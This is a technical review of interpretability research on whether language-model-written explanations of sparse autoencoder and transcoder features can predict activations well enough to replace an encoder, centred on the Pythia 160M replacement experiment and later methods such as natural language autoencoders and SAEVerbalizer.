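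A simulator with almost nine times as many parameters raised sensitivity by only 0.02. Giving the smaller simulator each explanation's detection or fuzzing score raised it much more. However, the AUC, which doesn't depend on a simulator's threshold for answering yes, rose only from 0.82 to 0.84.

Fine-tuning improved the simulator's specificity but lowered its sensitivity from 0.34 to 0.28. EleutherAI attributed this partly to the imbalance between active and inactive features. When most of the training examples are inactive, a model can get most of them right by predicting that the feature is inactive. EleutherAI thought a different mixture of examples might work better.

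Even these low F1 scores overstate how well the simulators would do on the full SAE, because they were tested on only 1,000 inactive features per text. With 50 active features, a sensitivity of 42 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, a simulator correctly identifies 21 active features, misses 29 and produces 100 false positives. That gives an F1 of 0.25, close to the measured 0.24. Over the full SAE, the same simulator would produce about 13,000 false positives, and its F1 would be 0.003.

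A wrong prediction would do less harm if the predicted feature's decoder direction were close to that of an active feature. To check for such near misses, EleutherAI paired the predicted features with the active ones so that their decoder directions were as similar as possible on average. Even with this lenient matching, the researchers saw no sign that the simulator was picking similar features.

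They also rebuilt Gemma's activations using only the active features that the simulator had found. This made the task easier because it kept the features' exact activations and excluded false positives. On some texts, the simulator found more than half of the active features but missed some of the strongest, and the KL divergence from the original predictions exceeded 10 nats. If the original model was almost certain of the next word, a divergence of 10 nats means the altered model gave that word a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

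### Ruling out 131,000 inactive ones

The simulator correctly rejected about 90 percent of inactive features, which leaves about 13,000 false positives among 131,000 features. EleutherAI estimates that producing coherent text would require rejecting 99.9 to 99.99 percent of them.

Raising the confidence threshold removes false positives, but it removes correct predictions faster. When the researchers counted a feature as active if the simulator was at least 50 percent confident, they got 9,000 predictions, which included 40 percent of the truly active features. When they required 99.9 percent confidence, about 170 predictions remained, more than three times the number of truly active features, and an active feature was among them only 1 percent of the time.

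A rough model gives much the same result for a simulator with an AUC of 0.82. Suppose the simulator's confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for active features and one for inactive ones, far enough apart to produce that AUC. A cut-off that admits 9,000 of 131,000 inactive features then admits 42 percent of the active ones, close to the 40 percent that EleutherAI observed. A cut-off that admits only 50 inactive features admits about one of the 50 active ones. A simulator can therefore have a respectable AUC and still fail almost completely to pick out the active features. The real simulator did worse at high confidence than this model predicts.

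For the last task, EleutherAI had the simulator rate the strength of only the active features, from 0 to 9. The ratings had a correlation of 0.16 to 0.21 with the true activations, so they accounted for at most about 4 percent of the variance. Their correlation with an activation's rank within its feature's own range was lower, at 0.08 to 0.11. Explanations written from the passages that activated a feature most strongly gave the best predictions of strength, although they had been worse for finding active features.

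### The full replacement in Pythia 160M

Paulo and Belrose ran all these tasks together on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. They trained a transcoder to imitate the feedforward layer, using 8 billion tokens from Pythia's own training data, and wrote explanations for its 32,768 features with the pipeline that became delphi. They then replaced the transcoder's encoder as follows:

1. Llama 3 8B Instruct reads a text with its last token marked, along with one feature's explanation, and rates from 0 to 9 how strongly the token fits. The researchers record the probability it gives each rating and take the weighted average.
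2. They convert the average rating into an activation, using a calibration described below.
3. After repeating this for all the features, they keep the 32 largest predicted activations and set the rest to zero.
4. The transcoder's decoder turns these activations into a layer output. Pythia predicts the next token, and the researchers record the loss.

With 10,000 texts, this required almost 328 million predictions. Because each text contributed only its last token, the errors couldn't build up across a passage. If the replacement ran at every token, attention in later layers would also carry forward errors from earlier tokens, so a permanent replacement would probably do more damage than was measured.

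The explanations replace only the encoder. The decoder and the skip connection (the transcoder's linear term) remain matrices that no text describes. Pythia 160M uses vectors of length 768, so the decoder alone contains about 25 million numbers, compared with about 4.7 million weights in the original feedforward layer. Even a perfect result would therefore have explained in words only part of what the layer does, namely when each feature is active.

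### Turning ratings into activations

Llama's prompt said that most tokens should be unrelated to the explanation, and that low ratings should be more common than high ones. Llama still gave high ratings several orders of magnitude too often. Using these ratings directly made Pythia perform about as badly as a barely trained model.

Paulo and Belrose corrected the ratings with quantile normalisation, which gives each feature's predictions the same distribution as its true activations. If $\hat y_i$ is Llama's average rating for feature $i$, the predicted activation is

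$$\hat z_i = F_i^{-1}\big(G_i(\hat y_i)\big)$$

Here $G_i$ gives the share of Llama's ratings for that feature that are no higher than $\hat y_i$, and $F_i^{-1}$ gives the feature's true activation at the same percentile. For example, a rating at the 99.95th percentile of ratings becomes the activation at the 99.95th percentile of activations.

If a feature is active at one token in 1,000, only the ten highest of 10,000 ratings become nonzero activations. A rating of 7 becomes zero if Llama has given the feature fifty higher ratings, and a rating of 2 becomes a strong activation if it is the highest. The calibration never reverses Llama's ranking of two texts for a given feature.

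Paulo and Belrose estimated each feature's true distribution from 10 million tokens, which took little compute because they only had to run the transcoder. They could get Llama's ratings for only 10,000 texts. With 1,000 texts, the average feature would be active about once, so the cut-off between zero and nonzero would depend on a single rating. They found that calibrating on 1,000 texts made the loss much worse.

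The calibration makes this a partly fitted stand-in, since it takes from recorded activations how often each feature is active and how strongly.

### What the replacement cost

Pythia's developers released copies of the model saved at many points in training, so Paulo and Belrose could express the damage as a share of the training data. Their estimates are rough because the loss on these texts did not fall steadily from one copy to the next.

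| Change to Pythia 160M | Comparable to a copy trained on |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with exact activations | 25% of the data |
| Transcoder with all activations predicted and calibrated | 10–15% of the data |
| Feedforward layer's output set to zero | About the same as the row above |
| Transcoder with uncalibrated predictions | Almost no data |
| SAE on the residual stream, exact activations | 10% of the data |

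The 25 percent figure seems to conflict with the 0.73 percent rise in loss that Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose measured for a transcoder of this design. Both can be true if the loss changes little late in training. The table expresses each change as an equivalent amount of training, so a large difference there may correspond to a small difference in loss. A 0.73 percent rise from the 3.19 nats measured here would be only about 0.02 nats.

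Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing only some of the features' activations with predictions and leaving the rest exact. When they started with the features whose explanations had the highest detection scores, the predictions did slightly less damage than setting the same features to zero, but they did more damage when the features were chosen at random. Without calibration, predicting even 20 percent of the features ruined the model's performance.

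The results were similar for an SAE on the residual stream at the same layer, tested on 1,000 texts. This is arguably worse, because zeroing the residual stream is normally a much easier baseline to beat than zeroing one feedforward layer.

### Picking 32 features out of 32,768

At each token, 32 features are active and 32,736 are inactive. Paulo and Belrose found that the uncalibrated predictions had a specificity of about 80 percent, which means about 6,500 false positives per token. The table shows how the false positives fall as specificity rises, and how many predictions would be correct if the simulator found half of the active features.

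| Specificity | False positives | Share of predictions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 3,274 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 33% |
| 99.95% | 16 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 83% |

In general, suppose that a dictionary has $N$ features with $k$ active at a time, and that a simulator has sensitivity $s$. It makes $ks$ correct predictions. For a share $p$ of all its predictions to be correct, it can make only $ks(1-p)/p$ false ones, so it needs

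$$\text{specificity} = 1 - \frac{k\,s\,(1-p)}{p\,(N-k)}$$

To find half of the active features and be right about half of those it predicts to be active, the simulator must correctly label 1 − 16/32,736, or 99.95 percent, of the inactive features. The same standard for Gemma's SAE, with 50 active features among 131,000, requires 99.98 percent. Larger dictionaries make the task harder unless their explanations become more exact at the same rate.

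Keeping only the 32 largest predictions stops thousands of false positives from reaching the decoder, but the true features still have to outrank the false ones. If Llama's ratings were no better than chance at separating 16 true features from 6,547 false ones, a true feature would make the top 32 only about once in every 13 texts.

### Fewer false positives, more misses

Calibration removes most of the false positives by making each feature active about as often as it really is. On average, the number of predicted features then equals the number of active ones:

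$$\text{true positives} + \text{false positives} = \text{true positives} + \text{misses}$$

False positives and misses must therefore be equal. If the simulator finds 16 of the 32 active features, it also predicts 16 wrong ones, and if it finds only 3, it predicts 29 wrong ones. Its specificity is above 99.9 percent either way, because it can wrongly predict at most 32 inactive features as active. Since calibration guarantees high specificity, it is weak evidence that the explanations are good.

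Calibration lowers sensitivity because many truly active features had ratings no better than those of inactive ones, so the new cut-off sets both to zero. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the uncalibrated predictions are not specific enough, and that calibration leaves them not sensitive enough.

A calculation suggests why the calibrated replacement ended up close to zeroing. Suppose that 32 features are active, each with an activation of 1, and that all the directions are perpendicular. Zeroing every feature gives a total squared error of 32. If calibrated predictions have sensitivity $s$, there are $32(1-s)$ misses and as many false positives, so the total squared error is $64(1-s)$. This is less than 32 only if the simulator detects more than half of the active features. The simulators in the Gemma study reached that level only when they also had the explanations' scores, and even then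 they produced thousands of false positives.

The same reasoning works for activations of different strengths. If the predictions have the same distribution as the true activations, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat z - z)^2\big] = 2(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[z^2], \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z\hat z]}{\mathbb{E}[z^2]}$$

where $\rho$ measures the match between prediction and truth, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The error is lower than that of always predicting zero only if $\rho$ is above one half.

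Multiplying every prediction by $\rho$ would reduce the error to $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]$, which is never worse than predicting zero. The squared errors, as multiples of the error from zeroing, are:

| Match between prediction and truth ($\rho$) | Calibrated, full size | Multiplied by $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Predictions that contain real information can therefore do more damage than no predictions if they aren't scaled down. Bills and colleagues avoided this in their test on single neurons by adjusting the scale of the simulated activations to fit the correlation. Quantile normalisation instead keeps the predictions at realistic sizes. Paulo and Belrose didn't try shrinking them, which isn't certain to help because squared error is only a stand-in for the loss. But the tie with zeroing doesn't show that the explanations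 contained nothing useful.

### How firm the comparison with zeroing is

Paulo and Belrose describe their main result in slightly different ways. In the abstract, they call the increase in loss "statistically similar" to that from zeroing, in the introduction "only slightly smaller", and in the conclusion they say they were "unable to outperform" zeroing. All three descriptions are consistent with a difference too small for the experiment to establish.

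They measured the damage as the median absolute change in loss so that a few texts with very large changes wouldn't dominate the comparison. But the median doesn't show how often the replacement failed badly, and the absolute value counts a text as damaged even if Pythia predicted it better after the replacement.

Paulo and Belrose also leave it unclear what the baseline removed. They describe it both as replacing the layer's output with zero and as predicting that every feature is inactive. These differ because a transcoder with every feature inactive still outputs $W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$, a linear function of its input plus a constant. If the baseline removed these terms too, the explanation-based replacement only tied with it despite having the skip connection.

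Mean ablation would be a harder baseline. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it to test SAEs because zeroing can push a model into unusual states and exaggerate the damage. A replacement that does no better than zeroing could well do worse than mean ablation, but Paulo and Belrose don't report this comparison.

One version of their experiment did beat zeroing. In it, they matched Llama's predictions to the true activations on the test texts themselves, rather than to the distribution of activations over 10 million tokens, which improved the loss significantly. Paulo and Belrose expect that the ordinary calibration would approach the same result with ratings on 100,000 texts, which would take about 3.3 billion predictions, but they don't claim this as a finding.

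Calibrating to the test texts reveals each feature's true activation values. If a feature is active on exactly three texts, it gets three nonzero predictions with the right values, and Llama's ratings determine only which texts get them. If it is active on none, all its predictions are zero. Getting these values requires running the encoder that the explanations were supposed to replace.

The result suggests that Llama's ratings put the activations in the right places often enough to help. Paulo and Belrose don't report a run with the explanations shuffled among the features, which would have tested this directly by showing how much of the improvement came from calibration alone.

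### Where the error comes from

The transcoder itself lowers the model's performance to the level reached with 25 percent of the training data. Predicting the activations causes only the further drop, to between 10 and 15 percent.

The dictionary can also contribute to this drop, because some features have no recognisable pattern to explain. Paulo and Belrose found this when they tested features without explanations. But for the features with the clearest patterns, accuracy in that test stayed above 75 percent, far better than chance, even on the weakest activations. Weak activations of these features therefore aren't just noise, and an exact enough explanation could in principle cover them.

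The calibration sample made a large difference in Pythia and may have determined whether the replacement finished slightly above or below zeroing. It can't explain why the simulator did so poorly in the Gemma study, where the researchers measured sensitivity and AUC without such calibration. Better calibration also can't correct a feature's ranking of texts.

A stronger simulator seems unlikely to close the gap by itself, at least within the range that EleutherAI tried. Increasing the simulator from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised sensitivity from 0.42 to 0.44 and AUC from 0.82 to 0.84. However, both models are from 2024, and neither study tried a much stronger model or a person as the simulator. A person given the same explanations might catch distinctions that Llama missed, or might do no better because the explanations don't contain them.

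Paulo and Belrose mainly blame the explanations. They found that features whose explanations scored higher on detection or fuzzing also had higher sensitivity and specificity in the simulation. This is limited evidence, because those scores also depend on how clear the feature's own pattern is.

McCann found that many features share a description with others, which is a stronger reason to think the explanations are at fault. If seven features share an explanation and only one is active at a token, the simulator has to predict all seven, guess one or predict none. A larger simulator can't remove this error, and calibration can only change whether it appears as false positives or false negatives.

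The explanations are therefore the most likely main cause of the loss beyond what the transcoder itself adds, but nobody has measured their share. Measuring it would require improving the simulator while keeping the explanations fixed, separately improving the explanations while keeping the simulator fixed, and recording the loss each time.

### Later experiments that pass activations through text

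As of October 2026, no replication or larger version of the Pythia experiment appears to have been published. Paulo and Belrose had planned a further draft with a less biased way of estimating the quantiles. In their 2026 work on testing features without explanations, they say the replacement attempt had "mostly negative results".

The closest later work is Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of a model learns to describe an activation vector in text, and a second, shortened copy learns to rebuild the vector from the description. The two copies are trained together, and training rewards descriptions that lead to a smaller squared error. On three Claude models, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variance. Always predicting the average vector would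 account for 0 percent.

This suggests that text can carry much more about a model's activations than the short phrases in the Pythia experiment did. But this method has advantages over that experiment, because the first copy writes a new description of up to about 500 tokens for every vector, whereas each of Pythia's features had one sentence for all texts. The second copy also learns to read these descriptions, whereas Llama worked from a prompt. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in their ordinary meaning. But the descriptions often contained false claims about the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for their themes.

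A high share of explained variance also doesn't prove that the text describes what the vector represents. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version in which the first copy reads vectors from 12 consecutive tokens. This version explained about 80 percent of the variance, but its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The researchers then trained a second copy to rebuild the vectors from only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, and it explained 64 percent. They didn't consider this a major problem for now, because their other evaluations showed no sign of it.

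The 64 percent suggests a problem with any replacement test that uses a trained simulator. A simulator that starts as a copy of the model can process the quoted words much as the model did and produce a similar vector, so it could score well even if the explanations added little. The Pythia experiment avoided this problem because Llama was a different model and had not been trained on Pythia's activations.

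*Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* (Hao, 2026) applied a similar method to all 24 blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B in a small experiment. The text describes the difference between the vector that enters the first block and the vector that leaves the last. Rebuilding this difference from the text explained 50 percent of the variance. The resulting predictions had an average KL divergence of 2.2 nats from the original model's, and the most likely next token was the same 29.5 percent of the time. Hao found that 20 of 100 sampled descriptions both gave a plausible account of what would come next and correctly identified which tokens the blocks had promoted or suppressed.

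Neither method could replace a layer in the way the Pythia experiment attempted, because each writes its description from the true vector, which the original layers must first compute. In the Pythia experiment, Llama had to predict Pythia's activations from the text and prewritten explanations.

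## Attempts to write more exact explanations

An explainer given only passages where a unit is active has no evidence of where the unit stops being active. This is one reason explanations such as "the word *stop*" are too broad. Most attempts at more exact explanations therefore give the explainer other evidence, such as inactive passages, the results of experiments or the unit's direction. Others change the form of the explanation.

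### Near misses and counterexamples

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) address explanations that are too broad and explanations that ignore a feature's other meanings. To detect overly broad explanations, they look for sentences that closely resemble those that activate a feature but don't activate it, and test the explanation on them.

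The "stop" feature shows how much the choice of inactive passages matters. Suppose that half of its active passages contain "don't stop" and half "can't stop", and that the scorer applies each explanation perfectly. The balanced accuracies would be:

| Explanation | Random inactive passages | Inactive passages that contain "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Every "stop" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
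| "Stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Random passages can't separate the first explanation from the third, but near misses reduce the first to chance.

Ma and colleagues explain features with several meanings using a set of components instead of one phrase. The "buffer" feature, for example, could have one component about separation and another about "buff" and "Buffy". A tree-based procedure then refines the explanation over several rounds. They report that the structured format and the tree-based explainer both improved the explanations, and that testing on near misses exposed biases in existing methods.

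Near misses work best alongside random passages. An explainer that compared "don't stop" only with other uses of "stop" might write "a word that follows a negation". This separates the two groups perfectly but wrongly predicts activity at "don't go". Accuracy on near misses also doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary text, where most inactive passages are easy to classify.

Counterexamples can overturn an interpretation as well as narrow it. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to track reasoning because they were more active on reasoning than on other text. A feature that responds only to words common in reasoning, such as "therefore", would also pass that comparison. The researchers inserted such words into other text to see whether the features would respond. They also had a language model write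 reasoning that should leave a feature inactive, and text without reasoning that should activate it. None of the features they analysed met their criteria for tracking reasoning. Their mathematical analysis suggests that one cause is the pressure for sparsity, which can favour simple, stable cues over the more varied content of a behaviour.

### Telling a feature from its neighbours

An explanation can pass a test that uses near misses from ordinary text and still fit another feature just as well. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score that tests the explanation on passages where its feature is inactive but the features that most often occur with it are active. According to McCann, testing with the near misses of Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi lowers an explanation's score for covering too many texts, but not for failing to distinguish its feature from a particular neighbouring one.

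McCann also proposes a correction that needs no new judgements from a scorer. It divides an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share its wording, so a score of 0.9 for "plural nouns", the label on 101 features, would become 0.009. This correction is crude. Adding "mostly" to one label would remove its penalty without making it more exact, and two features in different layers are penalised for sharing a label even if the reader knows which layer is meant. McCann has not yet tried either score on explanations that a language model wrote.

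Short explanations can be different for every feature. Telling 32,768 features apart takes 15 bits, and two words chosen freely from a list of 10,000 can carry almost 27. McCann argues that detection scores encourage explanations that several features share, because a general phrase that is true of a whole group can score as well as one true of a single member. Selecting an explainer for high detection scores then does not favor more specific explanations. Unique wording would identify a feature but would not guarantee correct predictions of when it is active.

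Lamsiyah and colleagues call the evidence for a description weak if it consists of selected activating examples, and moderate if the description predicts activity on unseen active and inactive examples. Stronger evidence includes difficult negative examples and counterexamples, and shows that the description separates the feature from similar ones. They add that the right test depends on the claim. For example, a feature for a grammatical contrast should keep tracking it when the words change, but that test doesn't suit a feature for one particular word.

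### Agents that run experiments

A body of text may not contain the closely related example that would expose an error in an explanation, but a language model can write one, and researchers can then test whether the unit responds to it. Bills and colleagues used this method when they asked GPT-4 to propose counterexamples and revise its explanations. Later systems relied mainly on experiments for evidence. An early one, MAIA (Shaham and colleagues, 2024), was used on neurons in vision models. Paulo and colleagues describe such systems as agents that experiment repeatedly in search of the best explanation.

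SAGE (Han and colleagues, 2026) is an agent that proposes explanations of SAE features, tests them against the features' activations and refines them, according to *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026). McCann notes that SAGE keeps several explanations in parallel, so that one phrase doesn't have to cover every meaning. PRISM also writes several descriptions for each unit, but from existing passages.

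Consider the SAE feature that was active on words such as "station" and "static" but not on "state". An agent might proceed like this:

1. From the active passages, it proposes "words beginning with *sta*".
2. It writes sentences containing other such words, including "state", and runs them through the model.
3. The feature is inactive at "state", so the agent adds an exception.
4. It tests the new explanation on further sentences.

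This works if the agent happens to try "state". Suppose 200 common words fit an explanation, but the feature is inactive on 10 of them. An agent that tries 10 of the 200 at random has a 59 percent chance of missing every exception. Exceptions that follow no rule are hard both to find and to describe, because one exception gives no clue to the next.

The agent also has to vary the part of the input that affects the neuron. Huang and colleagues' "days of the week" neuron seemed to depend partly on a preceding "on". An agent working from the explanation would probably vary the weekday before the preposition. It would also have to search ordinary text, as Huang and colleagues did, to find cases the explanation misses, such as "on Google".

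### Trained explainers

The explainers described so far are prompted general-purpose language models. In 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce instead fine-tuned one model to write explanations and another to simulate activations from them. They could then generate several explanations for each neuron and keep the one with the highest simulation score. Using fine-tuned models reduces the compute needed for this selection, but the selection can only favour qualities that the score measures.

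Another idea is to use the model under study to explain its own features. Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024) prompted a model for the meaning of a placeholder token and inserted the feature into the residual stream at that token. Paulo and colleagues point out that this could take less compute because the model's continuation serves as the explanation.

SAEVerbalizer trains a model to do this well. Meng and colleagues want to avoid two problems with explanations based on active passages. Such explanations may describe what the passages happen to have in common instead of what the feature represents, and every new SAE requires another run over a large body of text. Their explainer receives no passages at all. It gets a fixed prompt, and at one layer the feature's decoder direction is added to the vectors of several prompt tokens:

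$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat v$$

Here $h_s$ is the vector at token $s$, $\hat v$ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, $\bar n$ is the average length of the vectors at those tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, normally 0.2. The layers after the injection turn the altered vectors into an explanation.

Meng and colleagues trained those later layers on explanations from Neuronpedia and left the earlier layers unchanged so that the decoder directions would keep their meaning. A language model first filtered the explanations by checking whether each feature's passages shared a coherent pattern, whether the explanation was specific, and whether the passages supported it.

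They then tested the explainer on new features from the same SAE. A language model compared each new explanation with Neuronpedia's and judged whether the two agreed. For a verbalizer based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the agreement rates were:

| Explanations used in training | Features that passed the training filter | Features that passed a stricter filter | Low-numbered features, stricter filter |
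|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

The SAE's training method gives priority to low-numbered features, which may be why those features are easier. The trained model also worked on a smaller SAE from the same layer without further training, agreeing with Neuronpedia on 64 and 66 percent of the features in the first two groups. It did worse in late layers. At layer 53, with 24,000 training explanations, agreement fell to 27 and 25 percent. Meng and colleagues suggest that too few layers remain after the injection to process the direction, but each layer also had its own SAE with different features.

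Meng and colleagues stress that these rates measure agreement with Neuronpedia, not accuracy. An explanation better than Neuronpedia's could count as a disagreement. For one feature, Neuronpedia had "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and SAEVerbalizer wrote "forever", the word on which the feature was consistently most active. For another, Neuronpedia had "energetic social activities and atmospheres" and SAEVerbalizer wrote "lively atmosphere". The strongest token for that feature was always "lively". Both explanations add "atmosphere", although "lively" also activated the feature in passages about debates and music. The researchers selected these cases, so they don't show how often the new explanation is better. The filters also removed features without a clear pattern, so agreement across a whole SAE would be less meaningful.

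Some of the other examples suggest that collisions remain. Meng and colleagues present two features whose decoder directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.09, but SAEVerbalizer's explanations for them were "lessons learned" and "lessons". For another pair, with a similarity of 0.18, its explanations were "recent events and time" and "recent events". The researchers chose the pairs to show that related explanations change in the same way when the directions are reversed. But a simulator given only these phrases would probably predict much the same activity for both features in a pair.

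Another limitation of working from the decoder direction is that, in a transcoder, it might reveal little about what activates the feature. An SAE's decoder reconstructs the encoder's input, so a feature's decoder direction is usually related to what activates it. A transcoder's decoder instead predicts the layer's output from the layer's input. The Pythia replacement used a transcoder and needed information about what activates its features.

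A similar method, SAEExplainer (He and colleagues, 2026), also trains its explainer on preferences between explanations, using feature activations as a guide. Meng and colleagues couldn't compare the two methods directly because the methods use different models and SAEs, and the trained SAEExplainer models were not public.

### Sentences and rules

Huang and colleagues doubt that better explainers can fix every problem, because some problems come from language itself. They accept that ordinary language is expressive and that people can read it without learning a notation, but its flexibility depends on vagueness and context. They remark that "the explanations often need their own explanations". Even "years between 2000 and 2003" doesn't specify whether 2000 and 2003 count.

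They consider restricting explainers to a less ambiguous subset of English. But readers would need training to interpret it, so they suggest that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, may be better. They are also more optimistic about explaining how groups of neurons act together than about explaining neurons one at a time.

An earlier method of this kind, Neuron to Graph (Foote and colleagues, 2023), represents a neuron as a graph that connects the tokens that activate the neuron to the earlier tokens on which the activation depends. A computer can run the graph on new text to predict the neuron's activation without using a language model to interpret the explanation.

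A neuron from Huang and colleagues' study illustrates the errors in each form of explanation. GPT-4 explained it as "the word 'most' and words related to comparison". A simple rule, invented for this report, is "output 2 at the word *most*, unless the word before it is *the*, and 0 everywhere else". The first three rows of the table come from the study. The other three are invented, on the assumption that the neuron responds to "most" when it means the greater part of something.

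| Text | Neuron | GPT-4's sentence predicts | The rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a singular event for **most** people | Active | Active | Active |
| the **most** talented artist | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| their hostility towards each other | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| a **most** unusual request | Inactive | Active | Active |
| **taller** than her brother | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
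| for the **most** part | Active | Active | Inactive |

The sentence is right twice and the rule three times. The sentence is too broad, partly because "related to comparison" includes words that have nothing to do with "most". The rule avoids this problem but depends on a neighbouring word that is only a rough guide to the difference in meaning. Neither covers the third row, where the neuron is active on something unrelated.

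A better sentence would be "*most* when it means the greater part", which is right for every row except the third. The invented rows were written as if this sentence were correct, so they favour it. To match it, a program would need a grammatical parser or another language model to distinguish the senses of "most". Formal rules therefore seem best suited to features that depend on spelling, fixed phrases or position, which short English descriptions and token-based scorers handle badly. A rule for a feature that responds to sadness would need a long list of words and would still miss a sad story told in neutral language.

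The rule's one clear advantage over either sentence is that it predicts an activation of 2, which researchers can check against the recorded activations or feed directly to a decoder.

A program can also store exceptions that no one would put in a sentence, such as every word beginning with "sta" on which a feature is inactive. But with enough exceptions, the program becomes a table of recorded activations that explains nothing. The copy-suppression study showed a similar trade-off, as its calculated attention reached 61 percent only with about 100,000 fitted numbers. The component format that Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi use is a compromise that adds structure but keeps the explanation in words.

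### Putting a whole activation into words

Another approach is to describe the model's entire state at one token instead of explaining fixed units. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders are the most developed example. Chalnev independently came up with a very similar design, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed one in 2023 under the name "Consistency Lens".

Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and lists the features that a model would need to predict what comes next. One copy of the model learns to write these lists from the corresponding activations, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from the lists. After this stage, the rebuilt activations explain about 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the originals. The second stage trains both copies together, using reinforcement learning for the first copy,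 and raises this to 60 to 80 percent.

The first stage also helps keep the descriptions readable. In early experiments without it, some runs ended in garbled text even though the explained variance went up. An explanation can therefore get a high reconstruction score without being understandable to people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declined during training even with the first stage.

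The reconstruction is also less exact than the percentages may make it seem. If a description explains 75 percent of the variance, the typical error is still half as large as the activations' typical distance from their average, because 25 percent is left unexplained and √0.25 is 0.5. The researchers also scale every activation to length 1 before measuring the error, so the descriptions don't have to convey the original lengths. Anyone putting a rebuilt vector back into the model would need to get its length from somewhere else.

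Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used vectors rebuilt from descriptions to steer Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it the first line of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". They took the description of the activation at the end of the first line and changed rabbits to mice, carrots to cheese and "habit" to "house". They then rebuilt one vector from the original description and one from the edited description, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. At a sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

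Replacing the activation entirely with the vector from the edited description, scaled to the original length, didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. In the older Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where earlier research had located the planning of the rhyme. This shows that the text can carry information the model uses. But the experiment tested one deliberately altered vector on one rhyme and didn't measure the loss on ordinary text. Hao did measure how far a model's predictions shifted when they came from vectors rebuilt from unedited descriptions, but only in a small experiment.

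False claims in the descriptions are usually still related to the text. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text didn't mention. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

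Unlike an explanation of a single feature, a description of an activation applies to only one token in one text and cannot be used to predict the next activation. It does not need one phrase to cover all of a feature's uses, but every token needs a new description. If Pythia's 32,768 feature explanations average 20 tokens each (an assumed length), they total about 655,000 tokens, however much text the model reads. At 500 tokens each, descriptions of whole activations would exceed that total after about 1,300 tokens of text.

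The computation they require limits their use for now. The second stage of training on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 raised the explained variance from 38 to 71 percent, but it took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. They consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### No replacement test yet

Nobody appears to have published a replacement test for explanations from any of these methods. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report better explanation quality, Meng and colleagues report agreement with existing explanations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction and steering. The nearest result for formal rules is the 89 percent that the more specific account of induction heads recovered under causal scrubbing, but those heads still ran on their own trained weights.

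Higher scores on the usual tests wouldn't show that explanations are exact enough to build a working replacement, because false positives, the errors that matter most in a replacement, barely affect those scores. In Pythia's transcoder, a rise in balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 could still leave thousands of false positives at every token. Raising specificity from 99 to 99.95 percent would remove 95 percent of the false positives but add less than 0.005 to balanced accuracy, too little to notice in most studies.

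Most of the new explanations could replace the old ones in the Pythia experiment, with the same transcoder, simulator and calibration, so that any change in the loss would come from the explanations. Testing programs and graphs would take much less computation, because all 32,768 of them could be run at each token without using Llama for any predictions.
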